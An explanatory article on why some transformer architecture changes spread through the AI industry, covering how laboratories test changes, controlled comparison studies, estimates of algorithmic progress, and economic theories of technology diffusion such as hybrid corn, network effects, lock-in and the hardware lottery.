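# Why some neural architecture changes spread through industry and others die

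## The parts of a language model that change, and how adoption is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current models descend from the transformer, a design that a team at Google published in 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A model's architecture is its fixed design, which covers its layers, how they connect and what each one computes, but not its data or training method. Developers usually choose the architecture before training starts, because changing it later tends to mean training again.

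Researchers constantly propose changes to this design, but few reach the models that leading companies ship, and those that do can look modest. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with the flagship open models of 2024 and 2025 and remarked on how similar their structure still was. He asked whether the field had made fundamental changes or only refined the existing design. The answer differs from one part of the model to another.

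### One token's path through the model

A program first cuts a text such as "The ferry leaves at" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector to which every later layer adds its output. Some designs that separate a user's instructions from untrusted data give the same token a different embedding depending on whether it appears in the instructions or the data.

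The embedding of "leaves" is the same wherever the word appears in a sentence. Attention, the mechanism that connects tokens, treats its input as unordered unless position encoding marks the order, as Raschka explains in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Most later models use rotary embeddings, which rotate certain vectors inside the attention layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some recent models omit position encoding from some of their layers.

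The vector now enters the first transformer block, the unit that the model repeats dozens of times. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each of these layers has a normalization step, which rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a range where training is stable. Designers have changed both the formula for this step and its place in the block.

Attention is where tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i it compares the query with the key of every token j up to and including i, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

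a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_l / √d), with the sum over all l ≤ i

Here d is the length of a key. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σ a(i, j) v_j. In the example, "at" might put most of its weight on "ferry" and "leaves", which together make a time of day likely. Each layer runs many such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The largest GPT-2 has 25 heads per layer. While the model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and most of the widely used changes to attention shrink it or reduce how much of it the model must read.

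The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In GPT-2 it expands the token's 1,600 numbers to 6,400, applies a simple curved function to each and shrinks the result back to 1,600. Much of a model's factual knowledge appears to be stored in this layer's weights. Some later designs add a gate, which multiplies one set of numbers by another. Some replace the single layer with a mixture of experts, which has many feed-forward layers and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Designs that confine dangerous knowledge often reserve some feed-forward weights for it, so that a developer can switch those weights off.

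Both layers return their output to the residual stream by addition. In GPT-2's arrangement one block computes

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))
x ← x + FeedForward(Norm(x))

where x is the stream. The unbroken chain of additions lets training signals reach the earliest layers of a deep network. One group of changes replaces the single stream with several parallel ones that the layers mix. Another, recurrent depth, sends the stream through some of the blocks more than once, which buys extra computation without extra weights. Designs that aim at easier interpretation can touch any of these parts. Their developers may, for instance, force most weights to zero, so that a person can trace the few connections that remain.

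After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry, of which GPT-2 has 50,257. It then converts the scores into probabilities. For example, "noon" might receive a probability of 0.25.

### How a laboratory tests a change

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns from the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The pretraining loss averages this over N tokens:

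L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 4, which means the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Loss and perplexity are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

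Developers measure what a single change does to the loss by running an ablation, a training run that differs from a baseline in one respect. Raschka cites a simple example from Google's report on its Gemma 2 model, in which the developers compared a wide and a deep version of a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The wide one averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks and the deep one 50.8. Comparing finished models from different companies cannot show the effect of a single change, because their data, training techniques and settings all differ. Raschka notes that developers often document these poorly.

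A difference in loss is hard to value by itself, so laboratories convert it into computing power. A change has a compute multiplier of m if the modified model reaches with compute C the loss that the baseline would reach with mC:

L_new(C) = L_old(mC)

A small improvement in loss can correspond to a large multiplier. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power. A change that lowers the loss by 1%, say from 2.00 to 1.98, then has a multiplier of (1/0.99)^20, or about 1.22. This means the baseline would need about 22% more computing power to reach the same loss.

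That calculation counts arithmetic operations, but a laboratory pays for time on chips. How long an operation takes depends on its kernel, the low-level code that runs it on a particular chip. Engineers have spent years optimizing kernels for standard attention, while a new operation often starts with none. If a change has a multiplier of 1.2 but the model processes data at 80% of the old speed, the net result is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a small loss. Kernels may also explain why laboratories abandon some changes after adopting them. The French company Mistral had used sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but dropped it in Mistral Small 3.1 in March 2025. Raschka suspects that plain attention let Mistral use better-optimized code, since a sliding window saves memory but doesn't necessarily make responses faster. Mistral's documentation gives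 no reason, so this remains a guess.

Developers can't test every idea at full size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and developers tend to increase data along with model size, so the number of operations rises with about the square of the size. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes ten thousand times as many.

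Laboratories therefore use a scaling ladder. They train the baseline and the modified design at, for example, 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, plot loss against compute for both, and measure the gap between the curves. A multiplier that falls from 1.3 to 1.1 as the models grow will probably disappear at full size. One that holds steady justifies a larger test, and even a model a tenth of the final size takes only about 1% of the full run's compute. But some training failures appear only in very large models, and a small model's loss on short texts is a poor guide to how a design handles a million tokens or responds to later stages of training. A full run with a new design therefore still risks months of a laboratory's computing time.

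### What outsiders can see

Companies keep most of these tests internal, so outsiders see only the designs that companies both ship and publish. Developers of open-weight models almost have to publish the design, because nobody can run the weights without knowing the layers they belong to. Google DeepMind, for example, lists 30 layers and 25.2 billion parameters for one version of its open Gemma 4 family, with 3.8 billion parameters active for any one token. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a 12-billion-parameter version that takes in raw audio and image patches without a separate encoder.

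Google discloses far less about Gemini, its closed family. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, identifies the model as a sparse mixture of experts. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* referred readers back to that entry. For a robotics model of July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise referred readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has about one page on model training.

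OpenAI and Anthropic are similarly brief. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about one page long. The same section for the earlier GPT-5.6 describes where the data came from, how OpenAI filtered it, and how the company used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one large language model, trained on "a proprietary mix" of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors also describes two configurations of one large language model. The only firm architectural fact in all these passages is that Gemini 3 Pro uses a mixture of experts.

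There is some indirect evidence about closed models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Raschka found nothing unusual in them at first glance. They closely resembled Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Raschka speculates that leading developers converge partly because staff move between them. Closed models therefore plausibly use many of the same parts, but a company can keep its best ideas out of a model it gives away. Adoption is also hard to date, because a technique may become well known years after its first use. Many readers associate sliding windows with Mistral's 2023 models, but GPT-3 already used a similar local pattern in alternate layers, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper. Raschka noticed this detail only when he saw it referred to in the gpt-oss announcement.

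The main dataset on published designs is Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Each card covers one model release and gives its date, size, maximum text length, attention type, mix of layers and key-value cache per token. The gallery focuses on the part of the model that handles text and usually omits image and audio components. A companion table, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, covered 138 cards on 2 December 2026.

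These cards are an imperfect measure of adoption because Raschka counts each card separately, and a family of related models can fill several. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same 64-layer pattern of attention types. So do two models that other developers built on them, one by further training and one by adding a small adapter. Essentially one design decision therefore accounts for four cards. The table's 17 rows add up to 247 entries, but some models appear in more than one row because they combine several mechanisms. A model with 350 million parameters counts as much as one with 2.8 trillion. Claude, Gemini and the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models do not appear.

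Every card in the gallery has a field for attention, but normalization is mentioned only where Raschka thought it worth a remark. The gallery is therefore strong evidence of which kinds of attention released open-weight models use, and weaker evidence about normalization. It does not record what laboratories tried and dropped.

### GPT-2 beside a model of late 2026

Beam, which Reflection AI released on 16 October 2026, is useful to compare with GPT-2 because Beam's card in the gallery covers almost every part of the block.

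| Part | GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Beam (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion, all active for every token | 501.3 billion, 23.4 billion active per token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Position | Learned vector added to the embedding | Rotary embeddings in 43 layers, no position encoding in 9 |
| Normalization | Before each layer, using mean and spread | Before and after each layer, using magnitude only; also on queries and keys |
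| Attention | Every head has its own keys and values; every layer sees the whole text | Heads share keys and values; 43 of 52 layers see only 512 tokens |
| Feed-forward | One layer per block | One layer in the first 3 blocks; 256 experts with 8 active in the other 49 |
| Residual stream | Plain addition | Addition with scaling by depth |
| Key-value cache per token | 300 KiB | 208 KiB |

The GPT-2 cache figure comes from 48 layers, each storing 1,600 numbers for keys and 1,600 for values per token, at two bytes per number. Beam has over 300 times as many parameters but stores less per token. Its 43 local layers can also discard the keys and values for tokens outside their 512-token window, so the saving is much larger over a long text.

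Most language models since GPT-2 have omitted dropout, one of its components, without replacing it. Dropout sets random values in the network to zero during training, which keeps a model from memorizing data that it sees hundreds of times. Raschka points out that language models typically see their data only once, so there is little memorizing to prevent.

Although every row of the table differs, a description of GPT-2's block would still fit most of Beam's. Attention and feed-forward layers still alternate, and each still adds its result to a running vector. Some releases of November 2026 depart further. Tencent's Hy4 replaces the single residual stream with four. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layers in all. Older designs are still being released too. According to Raschka, a coding model with 33 billion parameters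 released on 24 October 2026 is a plain stack of 52 layers in the style of Llama, the model family Meta introduced in 2023.

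## How often proposed changes survive a controlled test

Published designs show which changes companies kept. To learn how the other proposals might have fared, researchers test many of them in the same model, training every version the same way. A team at Google ran the best-known comparison in 2021, and a team at the Chinese company Tencent ran a similar one with newer proposals in May 2026. In both, most changes failed to improve on the baseline.

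### More than 40 changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, wanted to explain why so few of the modifications proposed since 2017 had spread. Their baseline was a 223-million-parameter encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They tested translation in separate runs. Nearly all variants used the same hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each training step.

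Most variants did no better than the baseline, and many did worse. Those that beat it tended to be minor changes, to need more computing resources, or to have been first developed in the codebase used for the test. For example, a simpler normalization formula lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821 and slightly increased training speed. A more elaborate way of computing the output probabilities also reached 1.821 but cut training speed by more than a third.

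The success of changes developed in Narang and colleagues' own codebase suggests that gains depend on details of implementation. To check for coding errors, they contacted the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was right. To see whether tuning would help, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at the same stage. They concluded that modifications often fail to transfer between implementations and tasks.

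A change can still be good if it was developed in the same codebase that tests it. Mixtures of experts were one such change, and they later spread through the industry. Gated activations and the simpler normalization also did well in 2021, and Tencent's researchers included both in their baseline five years later. Newer proposals therefore had to beat a design that already included some of the easiest improvements.

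### Nineteen later changes at 1.2 billion parameters

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 modified designs with a baseline in the style of Meta's Llama 2. Ten changed attention, three the feed-forward layer, two normalization and four the residual stream. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens of English text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The main measure was the average score on 12 benchmarks, which include science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

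Two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores because each starts from different random weights. To measure this variation, the team trained the baseline three times with different random seeds and got 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. The mean is 0.4829, and the standard deviation (the typical spread) is 0.00208, which is the noise floor. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.002, so a single run that beats the baseline by that much is weak evidence of an improvement.

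The best performer was Softpick, which subtracts the average attention weight from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. It scored 0.4922, or about 0.009 above the baseline. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation gives a z-score:

z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 ≈ 4.5

Zhao and colleagues ran 19 tests and treated a z-score above 2 or below −2 as nominally significant, which corresponds to roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If none of the changes had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. A change then needs a z-score of about 3 to pass.

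| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 6 | 2 |
| No clear difference | 7 | 12 |
| Worse than the baseline | 6 | 5 |

Softpick and HybridNorm were the two improvements that passed the corrected test. HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalization steps, had a z-score of 3.19. The team then retrained the baseline and 12 of the modified designs at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged, meaning that its values grew uncontrollably and training failed. This happened with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Two other designs also diverged. Only Softpick both passed the corrected test and trained successfully at the larger size.

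Even Softpick's result is less secure than its z-score suggests, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs with a test that allows for this uncertainty. The test gave a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 when multiplied by 19 and would miss the 5% threshold.

The larger models, however, give some reason to think the headline result is too harsh. Seven of the designs that finished training at 3 billion parameters had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion, and all seven beat it again, by 0.009 to 0.017. Two of them had been within the noise at the smaller size, and one of those now came first. Softpick fell to sixth place. The team trained the 3-billion baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were. Still, a result within the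 noise means only that the test could not detect a benefit, and some of these changes may well have had one.

### Similar loss, very different ability

Zhao's team ranked designs by benchmark scores because a design can be seriously damaged with little change in its loss. Their clearest example is sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight independently, whereas standard attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens. Its loss was 2.547 against the baseline's 2.489, a little over 2% worse, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero.

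LAMBADA often requires a model to find one particular word earlier in the passage. Nearby words are enough to predict many other tokens, so a model can lose this ability without raising its average loss much. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to attention that spreads too thinly to pick out a single token. Their implementation may have made this worse because it divides each weight by the sequence length. No token can receive a weight above 1/1,024, while standard attention can put nearly all its weight on one token. They did not test another scaling. The drops they describe on individual tasks add up to at most 11 of the 16 points, so part of the failure remains unexplained.

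In a similar case from the 2021 experiment, transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, ended with a loss 2% above the baseline but scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against the baseline's 71.7. Across all the variants, though, Narang and colleagues found that loss predicted the ranking on SuperGLUE fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for question answering.

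A laboratory would probably have rejected sigmoid attention based on its loss alone. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), as in the earlier example of a compute multiplier, the baseline could match sigmoid attention's 2.3% higher loss with about 63% of the compute. A more dangerous change would barely affect loss and ordinary benchmarks but harm an ability that developers test only later.

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then extended each to handle longer texts. They varied four design choices that leading open models already use, including sliding windows and the sharing of keys and values between attention heads. Scores on a benchmark of 32,000-token texts ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and standard short-text evaluations before the extension explained only 17% of the variation. Sliding windows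 lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without shared keys and values, but by 9 points on average in models with them. Testing one change at a time can easily miss such an interaction. Normalizing queries and keys, one of the six nominal improvements in Tencent's test, also hurt performance on long texts.

### When a failed change may still be worth adopting

Neither team tuned the settings for each modification. The shared settings came from experience with standard transformers, so they probably favored the baseline. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special settings. That standard makes sense for a developer who wants an easy improvement, but a large laboratory has the resources to tune a promising design.

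Fortune (2026) reported in March that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had let an AI agent run 700 experiments on the training of a small language model. The agent found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, several of them adjusted settings. The agent also discovered that the model's normalization of queries and keys lacked a scaling factor, which had left attention too diffuse. A comparison that used this flawed version would have undervalued the normalization.

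Model size may also affect the results. Hyper-connections and attention residuals failed in Tencent's test but had shown gains in much larger models, and the team tested hyper-connections only in a reduced form. Some of the other proposals were meant for long texts, so they were unlikely to help on the test's 1,024-token sequences. For example, one variant limits extreme attention scores, but scores almost never reached the limit at this length.

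The team also gave no credit for lowering the cost of running the finished model. All 20 designs needed the same amount of arithmetic in training to within 0.13%, and the team did not score memory use or response speed. For example, sharing keys and values between attention heads shrinks the key-value cache, but Bertsch and colleagues found that it reduces performance on long texts. Developers who judged it only on quality would have no reason to adopt it, yet Tencent's baseline already included it.

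Two survivors out of 19 is a poor estimate of how often proposals succeed in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose the modifications to cover different parts of the transformer. They also excluded designs that replace standard attention with linear attention or similar mechanisms.

### A few changes account for most of the measured gains

Language models have become much more efficient, which is puzzling if most changes add so little. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from a statistical model in which this progress is largely independent of the amount of compute.

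Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied where algorithmic gains come from by removing components from a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A gated activation had a compute multiplier of 1.17, rotary position encoding 1.44, and moving normalization to the start of each layer 1.87. Multiplying the separate estimates for four modern changes gave a predicted combined gain of 3.55, but the team measured a gain of only 1.33 when it removed all four together.

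Testing an old component in a modern model can be like putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse than it did in the original car because the other parts don't suit it. The test would then exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. A laboratory that multiplies the gains from separate papers will probably overestimate their combined effect. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Curves fitted to models of several sizes give a figure of 1.33, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

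The team then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is loss, C is compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one without the four later changes and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses of the modern transformer and the LSTM equal shows that the transformer's multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles its advantage. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the benefit of the later changes stays roughly constant.

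Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data, which is not an architectural change, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a combined factor of about 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, an estimate they took from earlier research.

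These totals depend heavily on assumptions. In Epoch AI's reply, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepted that scale probably matters a great deal but objected to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude and to neglecting data quality. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930. In the revised version, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% produces totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored to measured results. The two largest contributions dominate throughout that range.

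Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the role of scale could be even larger. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixtures of experts grows with compute, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other. If so, a small test can greatly underestimate a change's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some changes may even harm small models but help large ones. Only organizations with a lot of compute could discover those. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern, that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use more compute.

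In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a separate estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with yearly combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better model recipes, which include training settings as well as architecture, gave a multiplier of 3.7, and better data gave 12. Patel and Han argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by preventing instability and easing memory limits. Their small runs could not measure this benefit, and their multipliers did not count savings in serving cost.

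## Economic theories of how technologies spread

Controlled tests measure how much a change improves a model, but a laboratory must also decide whether the improvement is worth the cost and risk of adopting it. Economists and sociologists have studied similar decisions by farmers, typewriter makers and car buyers. They disagree about how often the best technology wins, and their theories make different predictions about neural architectures.

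### Profit and hybrid corn

American farmers began planting hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing distinct lines of the plant, on a large scale in the 1930s. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why some areas adopted it earlier and faster than others. For each area he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed:

share(t) = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

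Here t is time in years, a sets the starting date, b sets the speed, and the ceiling is the share at which adoption levels off. Adoption starts slowly, accelerates and slows again. If b is 1, an area takes about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling.

Griliches attributed much of the variation in all three numbers to profit. Seed companies tended to enter the largest markets first. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land in hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. The South was later partly because its farmers had few good hybrids to plant before the mid-1940s, since breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality.

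Profit also affected how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) noted that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on better land. A 20% increase adds 10 bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only 4 to an acre that yields 20. Farmers with high yields and a lot of corn land switched fastest. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption leveled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids weren't profitable on the poorer land.

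A compute multiplier works like the percentage gain in yield. A multiplier of 1.05 saves about $24 million on a $500 million training run and $240,000 on a $5 million run. Griliches's theory therefore predicts that laboratories with the largest budgets will adopt a change first, and that a change that saves money only at some model sizes will never spread to every model. Writing kernels for a particular chip is like breeding corn for a particular locality, and a good design can look unprofitable until someone has done it.

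### How an innovation looks to its adopters

Griliches also tried and failed to explain differences between states with measures of living standards. He argued that personal and social differences affect which farmer adopts first but mostly cancel out across a region. These differences may not cancel out in AI, because only a few laboratories train the largest models, so one research director's preferences can matter.

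In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes, as seen by potential adopters, that affect how fast an innovation spreads. The last column of the table applies them to architectures.

| Attribute | Rogers's meaning | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | Lower loss, or cheaper training or use |
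| Compatibility | How well it fits existing practices and needs | Works with existing kernels and training code |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Number of new settings to tune |
| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale | Small models already show the benefit |
| Observability | Whether others can see the results | A published model uses it successfully |

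The theory predicts that drop-in changes will spread faster than equally beneficial changes that need new code. Architectures are also particularly hard to try out before adopting them. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. A laboratory can similarly test a small model first, but this is a less reliable test than a farmer's trial plot because some problems appear only at full size.

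Rogers's list is less useful when the attributes conflict, because it doesn't specify how much extra advantage makes up for poor compatibility. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since a change soon seems simple and compatible once everyone uses it.

### When the choices of others matter

Hybrid seed grows equally well whatever the neighbors plant, but some products become more valuable as more people use them. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyzes such products. The effect is direct for telephones, because a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. For computers it is largely indirect, because a popular machine attracts more software.

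In their model a buyer will pay r + v(y), where r is the buyer's basic valuation and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y expected users. Suppose, as a small addition to their model, that a new product is better by an amount q. At equal prices, buyers choose it only if

q > v(y_old) − v(y_new)

If the old and new products are compatible, their users form one network and neither product has a network advantage, so any improvement is enough to justify switching. If they are incompatible, the improvement must outweigh the whole difference in network value. Expectations can then be self-fulfilling, because buyers will pay more for a product they expect to dominate, which helps it dominate.

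Chatbot users gain nothing directly when other companies use the same type of attention. The indirect effects are much stronger, because once a design is widely used, people write faster kernels and better software for it, and more engineers learn how to fix it. Katz and Shapiro's model therefore predicts a large advantage for drop-in changes, which can use existing kernels, software and expertise. It also suggests that a laboratory that can write its own kernels will depend less on what others choose.

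Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, observed a similar pattern on the internet, where companies have replaced wireless and optical technologies quickly but repeated attempts to reform the core protocols have failed. Engineers call a change incrementally deployable if early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Replacements for the core protocols usually lack this early benefit.

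Firms may fail to make a change they all want because each is unsure whether the others want it. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied firms deciding whether to move to a new standard. If the firms all prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they all switch. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may be willing to follow but unwilling to go first, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. This implies that one large laboratory's successful public release of a new architecture could persuade several others that were already interested to adopt it.

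### How chance can lock in a technology

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can win even if every adopter makes the best choice available at the time. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two types of adopter, R and S, who arrive in random order and choose once.

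In the following example, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 7.5 + n_B |
| Type S | 5.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. If both types are equally common, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is 5 ahead, S-types also prefer it, because 5.5 + 5 is more than 10. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. If B gets 3 ahead first, R-types switch to B, because 7.5 + 3 is more than 10, and everyone chooses B from then on.

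The chance that A gets 5 ahead before B gets 3 ahead is 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%. On average, the market locks in after 3 × 5 = 15 adoptions. Apart from the benefit of popularity, A is worth an average of 7.75 to the two types and B is worth 8.75, so the market has a 37.5% chance of settling on the technology that is worse on average.

Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. When A first gets 5 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would bring S-types back to B. After another 100 adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 100. If popularity had no effect on payoffs, each type would keep choosing its favorite and the two technologies would share the market about equally.

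Kernels and training methods improve with use in much the same way, so early luck could help decide which architecture becomes standard. But the adopters in Arthur's model can't wait or change their minds, while laboratories train new models often and can reconsider each time. Arthur also pointed out that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further use run out. Lock-in should therefore weaken once engineers have little left to optimize in the standard design.

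The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that Christopher Sholes arranged its letters to stop the metal bars of an early typewriter from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and later machines avoided the jamming problem. But touch typing developed on QWERTY. Typists then learned QWERTY because most employers had QWERTY machines, and the supply of trained typists led employers to buy more of them.

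David attributed the lock-in to the need for machines and skills to match, costs that fell as the system grew, and the difficulty of retraining. Manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' habits because keyboards were cheap to change and the habits were hard to change. In AI, researchers can redesign a layer much more cheaply than a company can redesign a chip, so the same logic predicts that they will adapt new architectures to existing hardware.

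### How often harmful lock-in happens

David relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In 1996, Reason's *Typing Errors* called the QWERTY story false and its evidence "cooked". A 1956 experiment for the US government had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

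The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a wider objection. *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1995) distinguished three forms of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones. As Mises Daily summarizes them, a decision may simply last a long time, people may regret a decision they made with poor information, or they may choose an inferior technology even though they know of a better one. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two are common but denied that either shows a market failing to correct a known mistake. They considered the third implausible, and *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) reported no empirical support for such cases in private markets.

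Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that network effects usually cause a problem, arguing that ownership and contracts can often deal with them. For example, a company that designs both chips and models, as Google does, benefits through its models from any improvement it makes to its chips.

Arthur would answer that use itself can make a technology superior. He suggested that gasoline cars gained a small, temporary lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, and that this lead attracted larger manufacturers. A 1970 engineering study for NASA concluded that a modern steam engine could match a conventional one on weight and fuel cost. This doesn't prove that steam would have won, but it shows why gasoline's later success is weak evidence that it was always better. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of path dependence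 are subtler than the critics assumed.

The critics are more convincing about small changes to a transformer, because a laboratory can compare two normalization formulas in a few days and profits directly from choosing the better one. Arthur's argument is stronger for designs that need new chips or years of optimization before anyone can compare them fairly. The lack of a documented failure means little for those designs, because nobody has paid for the comparison.

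### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas in AI research often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good or better. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but training relies on multiplying large matrices, which ordinary processors did slowly because they constantly had to fetch data from memory.

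Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software mattered too, because for decades the main programming languages of AI, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules much better than neural networks.

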